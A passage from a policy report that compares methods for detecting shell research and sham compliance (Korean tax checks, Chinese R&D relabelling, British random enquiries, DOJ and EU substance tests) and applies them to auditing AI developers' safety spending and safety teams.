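Comparing texts can expose copied research. Software splits a company's report into short runs of words and searches for them in published papers and other companies' reports. An examiner then reads the matches, because researchers legitimately reuse descriptions of standard methods and quote earlier work. Matching results or photographs are much harder to explain than a matching introduction. As with the templated audit evidence in the Delve case, software that rewords text can disguise copying, but a company that invents a project still has to account for the materials, test data and failed attempts that real research produces.

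In register matching, the tax service compared its list of claims with lists from the science ministry and other bodies of companies whose institutes had no recognition or had lost it. This identified the 178 companies in the third row of the table. The method is cheap, requires no judgement about research, and can cover every claimant, including those nobody suspects. Officials still have to check the dates, since a company that lost its recognition in September may have a valid claim for earlier months.

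Register matching does not catch a shell institute with a valid certificate. It finds companies that failed to keep up their paperwork, which the most careful fraudsters are unlikely to do. It also depends on someone having already refused or revoked recognition for good reason, so the new inspection powers help the tax service too. AI regulators could make similar comparisons between the safety staff a developer reports in different states, or between the models it reports and those it sells.

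Insiders can provide information that the records lack. In autumn 2025, South Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission ran a month-long campaign for reports of research-grant fraud, including false registration of staff. It offered informants confidentiality and rewards of up to 3 billion won, according to a notice from UNIST, a national university (*2025년 「연구개발비 부정수급 집중신고기간」 운영*, 2025). A laboratory assistant knows whether anyone uses the laboratory, and a reward that large could outweigh the risk of losing a job.

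To try to prevent false claims, the tax service has also let companies request a review of their research before they claim the credit, an option available since 2020. The review can cover planned spending as well as past costs, according to Lee's *National Tax Service Introduces 'Pre-Review System for Research and Human Resource Development'*. Applications rose from 1,547 in 2020 to 2,440 in 2023. A company that files in line with the result avoids later checks of its claim, according to the National Tax Service's *연구·인력개발비 세액공제, 국세청 사전심사를 적극 활용하세요!* (2024).

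The offer makes sense for a small company unsure whether its work counts as research, but the companies that volunteer are probably more honest than average. The exemption also needs care when the company has not yet done the work, because a reviewer who approves a convincing plan cannot confirm that the company will carry it out.

### Alleged shell bidders for wildfire repair

On 3 September 2026 the tax service announced that it was using some of the same methods to investigate a different kind of shell. It suspected forestry contractors of using companies that existed mainly on paper to win contracts to repair wildfire damage. The investigation had only just begun, so the details below are officials' allegations.

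Officials first identified 5,331 companies from six years of public tender notices. One version of the story in Segye Ilbo, a daily newspaper, gives the number as 5,531, but the newspaper's other version, *유령업체 내세워 산불 복구 230억 낙찰*, and 최 (2026), *유령업체 동원해 부정입찰*, both give 5,331. Officials then picked out the 138 companies that had been awarded at least 1 billion won of work. Ten of these showed clear signs of tax offences, such as false invoices and invented costs. Officials linked the ten to 41 alleged shell companies, partly through shared representatives and telephone numbers.

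The alleged shells had entered about 6,500 tenders and won some 23 billion won of work. Shells are useful in such tenders because luck plays a large part in who wins. If 100 companies compete on equal odds, each has a 1% chance of winning. If one of them also enters five shells, it controls six of 105 bids and its chance rises to 5.7%.

Many of the tenders were open only to local companies, and one bidder moved its registered office 16 times in five years. An ordinary business reason, such as finding cheaper premises, might explain one or two moves but probably not 16. Investigators would learn more by comparing the dates of the moves with the dates of local tenders, since a company that always arrives shortly before a tender is probably moving to qualify for it.

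The allegations also show how a company can get past a payroll check. Forestry contractors need qualified engineers, and some allegedly rented engineers' licences and recorded the rent as salary. A recruiter told the broadcaster SBS that such engineers hardly ever come to work (정, *산불 현장마다 나타나…'혈세 700억 원' 빼돌렸다*). An official who looked only at payroll would find a qualified engineer with a regular salary. One contractor also allegedly paid about 1 billion won to nominal heads of its shell companies who did no work there.

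The 1-billion-won threshold was a practical way to reduce thousands of companies to a manageable number, but it can miss contractors that split their work among several companies. If the 41 alleged shells shared the 23 billion won equally, each received about 560 million won, well below the threshold. Officials could catch more of these cases by first grouping companies that share an address, telephone number or director, and then applying the threshold to each group. This would also group some innocent companies together, because small firms often use the same accountant or office building.

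Officials estimate the suspected evasion at about 70 billion won, three times the value of the shells' contracts. The estimate may include hidden income from the contractors' other business, and it could change substantially before the investigation ends.

### What recoveries and closures cannot show

The amount recovered from false claims depends on how hard officials look. The tax service assigned specialist examiners and regional teams to research credits in 2023, so better detection must account for part of the tenfold increase in recoveries since 2021. If 1,000 shells existed in both years, with equal claims, and officials caught 5% in the first year and 50% in the second, recoveries would rise tenfold with no increase in the number of shells.

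In February 2026 the tax service suspended its later checks of research credits for a year for about 13,500 small companies in special research zones, after one such company asked for relief (주, in *연구개발 기업 세부담 줄인다*). If recoveries fall in 2026, the suspension may be part of the reason. Dishonest companies in these zones also now know when they are least likely to be questioned.

Public announcements are an even poorer guide to how common shells are. Money Today's *National Tax Service, First-Half Tax Audit 'Public Announcements' Surge Fourfold Year-on-Year* (2026) reports that the tax service publicised four times as many audits in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, and criticises it for responding so quickly to messages from the presidential office. The wildfire investigation followed a television report and a public complaint by President Lee Jae-myung in May. That helps to explain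 why officials examined forestry contractors rather than another trade, though it does not make the allegations false.

The 27 billion won recovered in 2024 was less than 2% of the 1.44 trillion won in research credits that small and medium-sized companies claimed that year. This percentage does not measure the rate of false claims, because the tax service did not examine every claim and some of the recovered money may relate to earlier years or larger companies. Estimating that rate would require checking a random sample of claims.

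The number of institutes at small and medium-sized companies fell 13%, from 42,525 in 2022 to 36,953 in 2025. The figures come from a report by the Korea Evaluation Institute of Industrial Technology, which 성 (2026) summarises in *中企 R&D 경고등…3년 새 연구소 5500개 줄었다*. Someone looking for shell institutes might conclude that stricter checks had removed thousands of them.

The report instead treats the decline as a sign that smaller companies are doing less research, and argues for more generous tax support. Its other figures fit that explanation. Between 2022 and 2024, these companies' research spending fell by 812 billion won and their number of researchers fell by 10,386, both drops of about 4%. Closing a shell should not reduce real research, but it would reduce the reported totals if the shell had reported invented staff and costs.

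The number of institutes fell faster than the number of researchers, as one would expect if many of the closed institutes had hardly any staff. But the institute figures cover one more year than the researcher figures, and a weak economy would also close the smallest genuine laboratories first. The science ministry could test whether the closed institutes were genuine by checking the payroll and research records of a random sample for the year before they closed.

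## Estimating relabelled research in China and Britain

Estimates from China and Britain come closer than South Korea's tax recoveries to showing what share of all claimed research is false, because they cover whole populations of companies. In China, economists used a pattern in tax returns to estimate how much ordinary spending firms had relabelled as research. In Britain, the tax authority opens enquiries into randomly selected research claims.

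### China's tax cut for high-tech firms

China's InnoCom programme lets companies that qualify as high-tech enterprises pay corporate tax at 15%. A 2008 reform set the normal rate at 25% and made the research requirement depend on a company's size.

| Yearly sales | Research spending required, as a share of sales |
|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan | 6% |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% |
| Over 200 million yuan | 3% |

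A company must also employ enough graduates and researchers, sell high-tech products and pass a special audit. The lower rate applies to all of its profit, which creates a jump at the threshold that economists call a notch. A large firm that reports research spending of 3% of sales can get the full tax cut, while one that reports 2.9% gets none of it.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Only 8% of the records showed any research. Many of the firms that did report research reported an amount at or just above the threshold for their size. Small firms bunched at 6% but not at 3% or 4%, and large firms bunched only at 3%. Before the reform, when the threshold was 5% for every firm, firms bunched at 5%. Large foreign-owned firms, which already had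 low tax rates, did not bunch until the reform took those rates away. It is hard to explain all of this without the tax cut.

Like clustered pollution readings, however, bunching can have an honest cause. A firm at 2.6% might hire another scientist to reach 3%.

Chinese accounting rules provided a way to tell the difference. Firms record research as one kind of administrative expense, alongside office equipment, business travel and administrators' salaries. If a firm relabels some of its other administrative costs as research, the other costs it records fall by the same amount. Chen and colleagues found a sudden drop in other administrative costs at each threshold. For large firms, the drop was 0.8% of sales, or about 26% of the research the programme required. For small and medium-sized firms, it was 1.4% and 1.3% of sales. Firms in each size group showed no drop at the thresholds that applied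 to the other groups.

The researchers also checked whether firms understated their sales, which would make research look like a larger share of sales, or moved costs from other parts of their accounts. They found no sign of either. Firms would have had trouble inventing purchases, because the tax authority keeps the invoices between firms and their suppliers.

### One firm's choice

A hypothetical large firm has sales of 100 and spends 2.2 on real research and 5 on other administrative costs. It needs research spending of 3 to qualify. It can reach that figure by relabelling 0.8 of its administrative costs as research or by spending 0.8 more on real research.

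| | Stays below the threshold | Renames 0.8 | Does 0.8 more research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported research | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Other administrative costs | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Profit before tax | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Tax | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| Profit after tax | 7.50 | 8.50 | 7.82 |

Renaming saves the firm 1.00 in tax and costs it no cash. Real research leaves it only 0.32 better off, plus whatever the research is worth. If the firm's profit before tax were 5 instead of 10, the extra research would leave it 0.18 worse off, while renaming would still save it 0.50. The example leaves out the cost of certification and the risk of punishment, which may deter some firms from renaming.

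An inspector with only this firm's tax return would probably notice nothing, because other administrative costs of 4.2 are ordinary. The drop is visible only in averages across many firms.

### From the drop to an estimate

Firms that join the programme may differ from firms just below the threshold. They may be better run, for example, and have lower office costs anyway. The drop in office costs is therefore not a direct measure of relabelling, so Chen and colleagues built a model of how firms decide. In the model, each firm can stay below the threshold or reach it by doing more research, relabelling other costs as research, or both. The expected punishment rises with the share it relabels. Firms also differ in how productive they are, how hard they find it to expand their research and how much certification costs them. The researchers simulated 30,000 such firms and adjusted the model until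 the bunching at the threshold and the drop in office costs resembled those in the real data.

In the best-fitting version of the model, relabelling made up 24.2% of reported research on average. The share was 4.3% at the tenth percentile of firms and 42.3% at the ninetieth, and it tended to be highest among firms with few opportunities for useful research. In the model, only firms that raise their reported research to reach the threshold have a reason to relabel, so 24.2% is not an estimate of the relabelled share of all Chinese research.

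The programme also increased real research, by 16.4% at the median firm that responded to it. The model implies that doubling real research raises a firm's productivity by about 9%. Previous researchers had found that Chinese firms gained little from their research spending. Chen and colleagues think the gains looked small partly because some of that spending had never been research.

Several assumptions support the estimate:

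- Without the tax cut, research spending would have varied smoothly across the thresholds. The evidence for this is good, because the bunching moved when the thresholds did.
- The drop in office costs mostly reflects renaming. A firm might instead have started to record research that it used to leave under office costs, or cut its travel budget to pay for a scientist. The researchers tried assuming that a quarter of the drop was genuine in this way, and their other main estimates hardly changed. They do not report a test with a larger share.
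- The model uses the right formula for the expected cost of getting caught. An alternative formula gave a similar relabelled share.
- Large firms can stand for the rest. The model covers only them, because they do more than 80% of the research. As a share of the required research, the drop in office costs was about 23% for small firms and 33% for medium-sized ones, so the true figure for medium-sized firms could be higher.

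Chen and colleagues also used the model to compare policies. A larger tax cut produced more real research but also more relabelling. With the threshold at 6%, lowering the preferential tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points. They also considered an ordinary tax credit, which pays in proportion to research spending and has no threshold. The credit was a cheaper way to get real research than the Chinese programme if firms relabelled less than about 14% of what they reported, but considerably more expensive if they relabelled 24%. This is probably because officials have to monitor every claimant under a credit, whereas with a threshold they can concentrate on the firms that apply.

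### Britain's random enquiries

Britain's research relief has no comparable threshold at which firms could bunch. A company can claim for a project that seeks an advance in science or technology and has to overcome an uncertainty that a professional in the field could not easily resolve. Until 2024 there were two schemes, one for small and medium-sized enterprises (the SME scheme) and an expenditure credit mainly for large companies. Claims doubled in five years to 89,300 in 2020–21, and HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, could examine only a few closely.

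HMRC (2023) reported the results of its first random enquiry into the relief, which sampled 500 claims made by small and medium-sized companies under either scheme in 2020–21. Compliance officers set out to fully audit every claim and had finished 97% of them by publication. HMRC then scaled the results up to all such claims. It left large businesses out of the sample and estimated their error rate from past claims and compliance results.

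HMRC had put error and fraud at 3.6% of the relief, or £336 million. The new estimate was 16.7%, or £1.13 billion. For the SME scheme, the estimate rose from 5.5% to 24.4%.

That is almost the same as the Chinese figure of 24.2%, but the resemblance is a coincidence. The British rate is the share of relief that HMRC should not have paid, and it includes honest mistakes. About half of the claims had something wrong with them, yet HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10%. In a quarter of the claims the company had done no qualifying research at all, though nothing suggested that it meant to deceive. In another 19% the research was real but the company had claimed too much. (HMRC's tables put wholly invalid claims at 14%, perhaps because it had scaled those figures up to the whole population.)

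TaxWatch's *The SME R&D tax relief scheme* describes the overall split between error and fraud as unknown. That seems right, because HMRC counted a claim as fraud only if a caseworker found evidence of deliberate misrepresentation, and a careful fraudster would leave little of it. Many of the companies with no qualifying research may sincerely have believed they were doing some, while others may have chosen not to check.

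In the sample, 78% of the value of claims for less than £10,000 of spending was invalid, compared with 13% for claims for more than £1 million. The rate was 38% for first-time claimants and 22% for the rest. It was about the same for companies that used a specialist research-claims agent (25%) as for those that didn't (24%), which is surprising given how much HMRC worries about unscrupulous agents. The rates for smaller groups are less reliable. Education had the highest rate of any sector, at 87%, but a sample of 500 would contain only about nine education claims.

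HMRC has repeated the exercise every year. Its *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* gives the second set of results, and its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026*, published in July 2026, gives the latest.

| Year | SME scheme | Expenditure credit | Both | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 24.4% | 3.6% | 16.7% | £1.13 billion |
| 2021–22 | 25.8% | 4.6% | 17.6% | £1.34 billion |
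| 2022–23 | 14.7% | 3.3% | 9.9% | £759 million |
| 2023–24 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% | £493 million |
| 2024–25 (projection) | 11.0% | 3.1% | 5.3% | £442 million |
| 2025–26 (projection) | 11.0% | 4.4% | 5.3% | £475 million |

In the last two rows, the first column covers the scheme that replaced SME relief for loss-making companies that do a lot of research, and the second covers a merged credit open to everyone. HMRC calls these figures illustrative. It will probably not have results from random checks for 2025–26 until its accounts for 2028–29.

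The sampling error is large. For the SME scheme in 2023–24, HMRC gives a 95% range of 7.4% to 15.5% and says the fall from the previous year's 14.7% is not statistically significant. Even 11.1% is among the highest rates reported for any government spending programme. The National Audit Office again qualified its opinion on HMRC's accounts for 2025–26, partly because of error and fraud in research relief.

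HMRC caseworkers now also review a random sample of large businesses' claims on paper, and they found an error rate of 1.3% for 2023–24. This is better evidence than the earlier assumptions, but a desk review can miss errors that a full audit would find.

### The rule changes and the complaint about genuine claims

The government had already started to tighten the relief when the first results came out, and it tightened it further afterwards. From April 2023 it made the SME scheme less generous and required first-time claimants to notify HMRC in advance. From August 2023 a company had to claim online, describe its research on an additional information form, name a senior officer who supported the claim and identify any agent involved. The two schemes merged in April 2024. According to Cooper Parry's *HMRC Annual Report 2024-25*, HMRC's research-relief compliance staff grew from 100 in 2021–22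 to more than 500 in 2024–25.

Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) attributes the fall in error and fraud to more compliance work and tighter regulation. Both probably helped, but so many changes came close together that nobody can say how much each contributed. The SME rate fell most in 2022–23, from 25.8% to 14.7%. If the 14.7% figure comes from claims companies submitted during that year, as the audit office's notes suggest, the fall happened before the information form existed, so the extra inspectors and the publicity about them are a more likely cause than the form.

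Advisers complained about the enquiries. The *Taxation* article *Learning from the R&D tax relief enquiry process*, by a firm that prepares claims, accepts that HMRC's approach is partly justified but objects that the random programme is "catching genuine claims in its net". The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023) urged that action against error and fraud should not harm genuine claims.

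Random enquiries have to include genuine claims, because otherwise they could not measure how common such claims are. They did burden honest companies, but they covered only 500 of nearly 90,000 claims. Wrongful rejection would be more serious, because it would harm the company and distort the estimate. If 15% of claims by value were truly invalid and inspectors wrongly rejected 5% of the valid remainder, HMRC would report a rate of about 19%. Such mistakes are plausible, because a tax inspector has to judge whether a professional in a field such as software engineering could easily have solved the problem. Neither complaint includes a count of wrongly rejected claims. HMRC could produce one by having independent specialists re-examine a random sample of the rejections without telling them what the first inspector decided.

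### What each method needs and misses

| | Bunching in China | Random enquiry in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A sharp threshold with a large reward | A complete list of claims |
| Data | Existing tax returns from many thousands of firms | Full audits of a few hundred claims a year |
| Main source of error | Something other than renaming may lower office costs at the threshold | Inspectors may reject valid claims or accept false ones |
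| What it misses | Relabelling by firms with no threshold to reach, and renaming of costs outside the accounts studied | Well-hidden falsehoods, and the difference between mistake and deceit |
| Can it identify individual firms? | No | Yes, those in the sample |

The Chinese method takes little work once researchers have the data, and firms cannot easily prepare for it because nobody visits them. But it counts as real research everything that firms did not relabel. A British auditor may decide that the same project was routine engineering, so random enquiries catch a kind of false claim that the Chinese estimate counts as genuine.

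British enquiries are slow. A two-year delay would matter more for AI than it does for a tax relief, because a model may be obsolete before the result appears.

### Measuring AI safety spending

Either method would need a common definition of safety spending, which AI developers do not have. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on building and testing its models might put $15 million of that into alignment research, $20 million into tests for dangerous abilities, $25 million into protecting model weights from theft and $60 million into training models on human ratings, which is partly product work. If safety means only the first two items, the company spends 3.5% on it. If it means all four, the company spends 12%. The company could honestly report either figure, and the gap between them is far larger than the relabelling Chen and colleagues found.

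A regulator could define safety spending by its purpose, by a list of activities or by the team that does the work. Defining it by purpose is closest to what the public cares about but requires inspectors to judge motives. A list is easier to check, though companies would soon describe their product work as listed activities. Counting the safety team's budget would be simplest, but a company could inflate it as easily as the team's headcount. Britain's relief has a fairly detailed definition based on an international standard, and about half of the claims were still wrong in some way. A looser definition of AI safety would probably lead to a higher share of wrong claims.

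Developers would also have to keep accounts that separate safety from the work most easily confused with it. Researchers could detect relabelling in China because the tax records listed research and office costs separately. If an AI company publishes only its safety spending, outsiders cannot tell whether an increase came with an equal fall in spending on product testing. A chip supplier's invoices can confirm how much computing capacity a developer bought, but not which jobs the developer ran on it.

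Even with good accounts, there would be too few firms for the bunching method to work. The method also needs a threshold, and none of the AI laws and codes discussed earlier sets a minimum share of spending for safety. Suppose a legislature set one at 3% and nine developers reported. If their true shares were spread evenly between 0% and 9%, there would be about a 9% chance that two or more fell between 3% and 3.5% without any relabelling. Two companies just above the threshold would be a reason to ask questions, but they would not support an estimate of relabelling.

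Random sampling is still possible because one large developer has many projects. An inspector would ask for a list of every project the company counts as safety work, check that the costs add up to the reported total, and pick some projects at random. The inspector would then check who worked on each one, what computing power it used and what it produced. If a company listed 400 projects and 10 of the 40 sampled turned out to be ordinary product work, the best estimate would be that 25% of the list was relabelled, with a 95% range of roughly 12% to 38%. Finding the same share in a sample of 100 would narrow the range to about 18% to 32%.

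These percentages are shares of projects, not of spending. A single training run can cost more than dozens of small studies, so the inspector should examine all of the most expensive projects and sample the rest. The inspector could also check a few projects from outside the list to see whether the company's staff apply the definition consistently. Some of these may contain real safety work that the company forgot to count.

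Sampling model releases would answer the narrower question of whether the developer did the safety work it reported for each one. If a company released 12 models or major updates in a year and skipped the promised tests on three, an inspector who examined three releases at random would have a 38% chance of missing all three failures. Examining six would cut that to 9%. With so few releases, a regulator that has the resources should examine them all.

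## Indicators that separate working units from shells

An inspector who picks safety projects at random still has to decide whether the work behind each one is real. Prosecutors face a similar problem with compliance departments, as do tax officials with letterbox companies, and both groups have produced lists of tests. American prosecutors still use theirs, but the European Union abandoned its list for letterbox companies before it became law.

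### The Justice Department's questions about paper programmes

When American prosecutors decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek, they consider its compliance programme, which is the policies, staff and checks meant to keep employees within the law. A good programme can earn lenient treatment, so managers have a reason to present one whether or not it works. JD Supra, a legal publishing site, quotes a warning from the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission that they have often met programmes that were "strong on paper" but that management had failed to implement.

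In the latest edition of the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors start from three questions:

1. Is the programme well designed?
2. Does the company apply it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and power for it to function?
3. Does it work in practice?

This edition came out on 23 September 2024 and is the fifth, according to Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues in *Key Insights from DOJ’s September 2024 Update* (2024).

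Birch, the imaginary AI developer whose eight-person safety team does almost no work, could do well on the first question by paying a good lawyer to write its policies. It would struggle with the other two, which prosecutors break down into more detailed questions. The first three below already appeared in an early edition of the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*:

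- How do compliance staff compare with colleagues in other important departments in pay, rank, resources and access to senior decision-makers, and how many of them have left?
- Do they report directly to anyone on the board, and how often do they meet the board?
- What part have they played in the company's business decisions?
- Has the company stopped or changed a deal because they raised concerns?
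- How does the technology the company uses to find risks compare with what it uses to find business?
- Has anyone tested the hotline for reporting misconduct by following a report from start to finish?

The last question resembles the New York State Comptroller's test calls about hiring software.

None of these questions has a pass mark. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors to judge each company by its own size, industry and other circumstances. This is fair to small companies and makes the test hard to cheat, but two prosecutors could reach different conclusions from the same facts. Prosecutors also examine most of these programmes after something has apparently gone wrong, so they may not know how many programmes at companies with no suspected misconduct would look just as weak under questioning.

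On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche extended the approach to companies that develop or use AI. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, describes the test most relevant to shell units. Prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of its staff's instructions, warnings and decisions, and of what the AI system did. One suggested question is whether independent personnel could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside suppliers.

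Alder, the more careful of the two imaginary developers, could produce records of the test result, the warning, the decision to wait and the engineers' repair for the model it held back for six weeks. Different people would have made these records at different times. Birch, the other developer, could produce only its quarterly summary.

The test can also count against honest companies. Blanche said prosecutors should examine whether a company's choice of zero data retention, under which an AI provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs, was reasonable. A hospital might choose it to protect patients' privacy and then be unable to reconstruct what its AI agent did, so prosecutors also have to ask whether the company kept other evidence.

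Under Blanche's memorandum, as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, prosecutors may give credit to a programme that devoted appropriate attention and resources to AI even if it did not prevent misconduct. Detecting a problem early enough to fix and report it can count strongly in the company's favour. Instructing an AI system to "follow the law", an easy form of nominal compliance, does not by itself establish that a programme is effective.

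The memorandum creates no new legal duties and does not require companies to keep any particular records. A company without them loses only the credit it might have earned if prosecutors ever investigate it. The Department of Justice (2026) announcement of the guidance quoted Stephen Weiss, co-chair of the department's AI task force, who encouraged companies to limit what their agents may do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing. Of these three measures, only independent testing would show an outsider whether the company does the other two.

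### The European Union's Unshell proposal

The European Commission proposed the "Unshell" directive in December 2021 to stop companies with little real activity from claiming tax benefits. The proposal used three filters to identify companies at risk, then required those companies to report on their substance.

A company passed through the filters, and so had to report, only if all three of these applied over the previous two years:

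- More than 75% of its revenue came from sources such as interest, dividends and royalties, which take few staff to earn.
- At least about 60% of the relevant assets or income involved other countries.
- It had outsourced its daily administration and its decisions on significant functions.

In its tax return, the company then had to show that it had premises of its own or for its exclusive use, and an active bank account in the EU. It also needed either a qualified director living in or near the country, or full-time staff, most of whom did. The director had to take decisions actively and independently, and could not also run unrelated companies. Tax authorities would presume that a company failing any of these requirements was a shell. Unless the company rebutted the presumption with other evidence, it would lose tax advantages under treaties and EU law.

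Premises and bank accounts are weak indicators because a shell can buy both within weeks. The premises test could also have failed an honest company that shared an office. Hiring a director costs more, and the ban on running unrelated companies would have excluded professionals who lend their names to dozens of firms. But a tax official would still have had to judge whether the director made any decisions or only signed what the parent company sent.

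EU tax law requires the agreement of every member state, and governments could not agree on what should happen to a company classed as a shell. In June 2025 finance ministers ended work on the proposal. They concluded that it would overlap with existing duties to report cross-border tax arrangements, and that changing those duties could achieve much the same result. No tax authority ever used the tests, so the decision to abandon the proposal is not evidence that they would have failed.

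The filters are the more useful part for AI regulators. They take little effort to apply and would have spared most ordinary companies further questions. A regulator could similarly start with safety units that have outsourced their testing or whose staff all hold other jobs.

### Seven substance indicators

Most of the Commission's tests concerned a company's physical presence, while the Justice Department asks more about whether people have power and use it. Power is much more relevant to a safety unit, because such a unit needs little more than desks and computer access. The table applies this idea to seven observable facts. "Partly" in the last column means an inspector can measure the amount but has to judge what it represents.

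| Indicator | Case that supports it | How a shell could fake it | Honest units it would wrongly flag | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated staff time | A South Korean company registered administrative staff as researchers on state grants | List product engineers and invent their timesheets | Small units whose staff also do other work; units that automate most of their testing | Partly |
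| Budget and computing power used | OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never got close to its promised 20% of computing power | Relabel ordinary model training as safety work | Units doing theoretical research, which needs little computing power | Partly |
| Access to models before release | OpenAI's outside testers finished after its own staff had used the model widely | Give the unit an older version, or access on the last day | Units that study future systems, not the next product | Measured |
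| Dated working records | South Korean consultancies wrote research notes for clients that had done no research | Backdate files or generate them with AI | Informal teams; teams that write little down for security reasons | Partly |
| Findings that went against the company | Only nine of 386 published ratios in New York's hiring audits fell below 0.8, though auditors said many tools do | Report trivial faults and leave out serious ones | Units whose products are sound or whose engineers fix faults early | Judged |
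| Decisions changed or delayed | An unresolved fire hazard did not keep the Nimrod aircraft on the ground | Describe a commercial delay as a safety delay | Units that advise so early that nothing needs to change later | Judged |
| Results an outsider can reproduce | Back-checks in Gujarat exposed auditors' false readings | Tune the model to a known test | Units whose results are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to share | Measured |

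The evidence for the seven indicators is uneven. Reproducible results have the best support, from a field experiment. The evidence on computing power comes from anonymous sources describing one team. Changed decisions have the weakest support, because the Nimrod is a single case from another industry and its safety case failed for several reasons at once.

A changed decision is nevertheless one of the most expensive indicators to fake. The developer in the earlier example saved $19 million a year by producing only the paperwork of a safety unit. Adding eight names to a staff list would cost it almost nothing. But if a new model would earn $5 million a week, holding it back for six weeks to look careful would cost $30 million, which is more than the developer saves in a year by not doing the safety work.

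An organisation could attribute a delay to safety when it had another cause, such as the late arrival of chips. An inspector can check for a warning written before the delay and ask its author what the engineers changed in response. A changed decision and a dated record are therefore more convincing together than either is alone.

Changed decisions and adverse findings are weak indicators for new units. The companies that signed the White House accord have committed to setting up internal teams and hiring outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). They want the independent committees that will oversee those teams to meet by 31 January 2027. Even a good team formed in December may have changed no decisions by then. Staff time, computing power and access to models would be fairer tests in the first months.

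### How much a second indicator adds

Any indicator will miss some shells and flag some working units. Suppose a register lists 1,000 units, of which 100 are shells, and an indicator flags 80% of the shells and 10% of the working units. It would flag 80 shells and 90 working units, so only 47% of the flagged units would be shells. An official who treated every flag as proof would be wrong more often than right.

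A second indicator with the same error rates helps a good deal if the two are independent, meaning that working units flagged by the first are no more likely than other working units to be flagged by the second, and the same holds among shells. Of the units the first indicator flagged, the second would then flag 64 of the 80 shells (80%) and nine of the 90 working units (10%), so 88% of the units with two flags would be shells.

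| Rule for flagging a unit | Shells flagged (of 100) | Working units flagged (of 900) | Shells as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First indicator alone | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Both indicators, independent | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Both indicators, correlated | 72 | 45 | 62% |
| Either indicator, independent | 96 | 171 | 36% |

In the third row, each indicator still flags 80% of shells and 10% of working units overall, but the two tend to flag the same ones. The second flags 90% of the shells that the first caught and half of the working units that the first wrongly flagged. This could happen if both indicators depend on size. A genuine three-person unit has few staff hours and few working records, so an inspector who counts both is partly measuring size twice. If the second indicator flagged exactly the same units as the first, the share would stay at 47%.

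Indicators are more likely to be independent if they come from different sources. Headcount and salary spending both depend on the company's own staff list, so one false list makes both wrong. A company would find it much harder to falsify both a cloud-computing supplier's log and an outside laboratory's retest.

Requiring both flags also misses more shells, 36 instead of 20. Counting either flag misses only four but leaves an official with 267 units to examine, most of them honest. That extra work may be worthwhile if a flag leads only to a visit. A penalty needs much stronger evidence than even two flags, because nine of the 73 units with both are innocent.

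The result also depends heavily on how common shells are. If only 10 of the 1,000 units were shells, the first indicator would catch eight of them but also flag 99 working units, so only 7% of its flags would be right. Filters like those in the Unshell proposal can help with this problem. Suppose a low-effort filter narrows the register with 100 shells to 300 units, including 90 of the shells. The first indicator would flag 72 shells and 21 working units, so 77% of its flags would be right, provided the filter and the indicator were independent.

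All these rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI safety units. An authority could measure them by investigating a random sample of units and checking which indicators would have identified the shells. Some plausible indicators may turn out to be useless, as a claimant's use of a specialist agent did in Britain's enquiries into research tax relief.

Statistical screening makes sense for New York's employers or South Korea's tens of thousands of company research institutes. Frontier developers are few enough for a regulator to examine them all, so the indicators are more useful there as a checklist for each examination than as a way of choosing which developers to visit.

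### What happens once the indicators are public

Companies adapt to indicators they know about, as Chinese firms did when they bunched at the research threshold. If a regulator announced that a genuine safety unit has at least ten full-time staff, many units would soon have exactly ten.

Working units adapt too, which can be useful. Suppose that after the regulator publishes the first indicator in the example, half of the shells it used to catch learn to avoid it, and half of the working units it used to flag start keeping better records. The indicator would then flag 40 shells and 45 working units. Shells would still make up 47% of the units flagged, but the indicator would catch only half as many of them as before.

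There are still good reasons to publish the indicators. Companies should be able to find out what an authority expects of them, and Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward gave predictability as one purpose of the Justice Department's AI guidance. Employees, journalists and investors can also use public indicators. For example, an engineer who knows that her company has wrongly counted her as full-time safety staff can report it.

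A regulator can publish the kinds of evidence it looks for without revealing which units, projects or dates it will check. The Justice Department does something like this when it publishes questions but no passing scores. The approach works best for evidence that a company cannot quickly produce or easily alter, such as a year of computing logs held by its supplier.

Honest companies may also waste effort on satisfying the indicators. A team whose funding depends on changing decisions might delay a safe model to prove its influence, or save minor objections for the end of the year. The regulator would then have created a means–ends gap, with staff working hard at something that makes nobody safer. This risk is greatest for the two indicators in the table that rest on judgement, and it is a strong argument against setting numerical targets for them.

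### Compliance work done by AI

Writing a safety document has always been easier than making a system safe, but a long and detailed document used to show at least that somebody had spent time on it. AI systems are making length and detail unreliable as evidence of that effort. An official who compared two of Birch's quarterly summaries might notice that its lawyer had reused the text. With an AI system, the lawyer could produce a new, well-argued risk assessment every quarter within minutes, along with matching records of meetings that never took place.

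O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, make the more hopeful case that AI will lower the cost of real compliance. The two lawyers place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI. They divide compliance costs into administrative costs, such as paperwork, and substantive costs, such as redesigning a product, and expect AI agents to reduce both. An agent could attack another model to find its weaknesses, run safety tests, watch for incidents, follow changes in the law and file reports.

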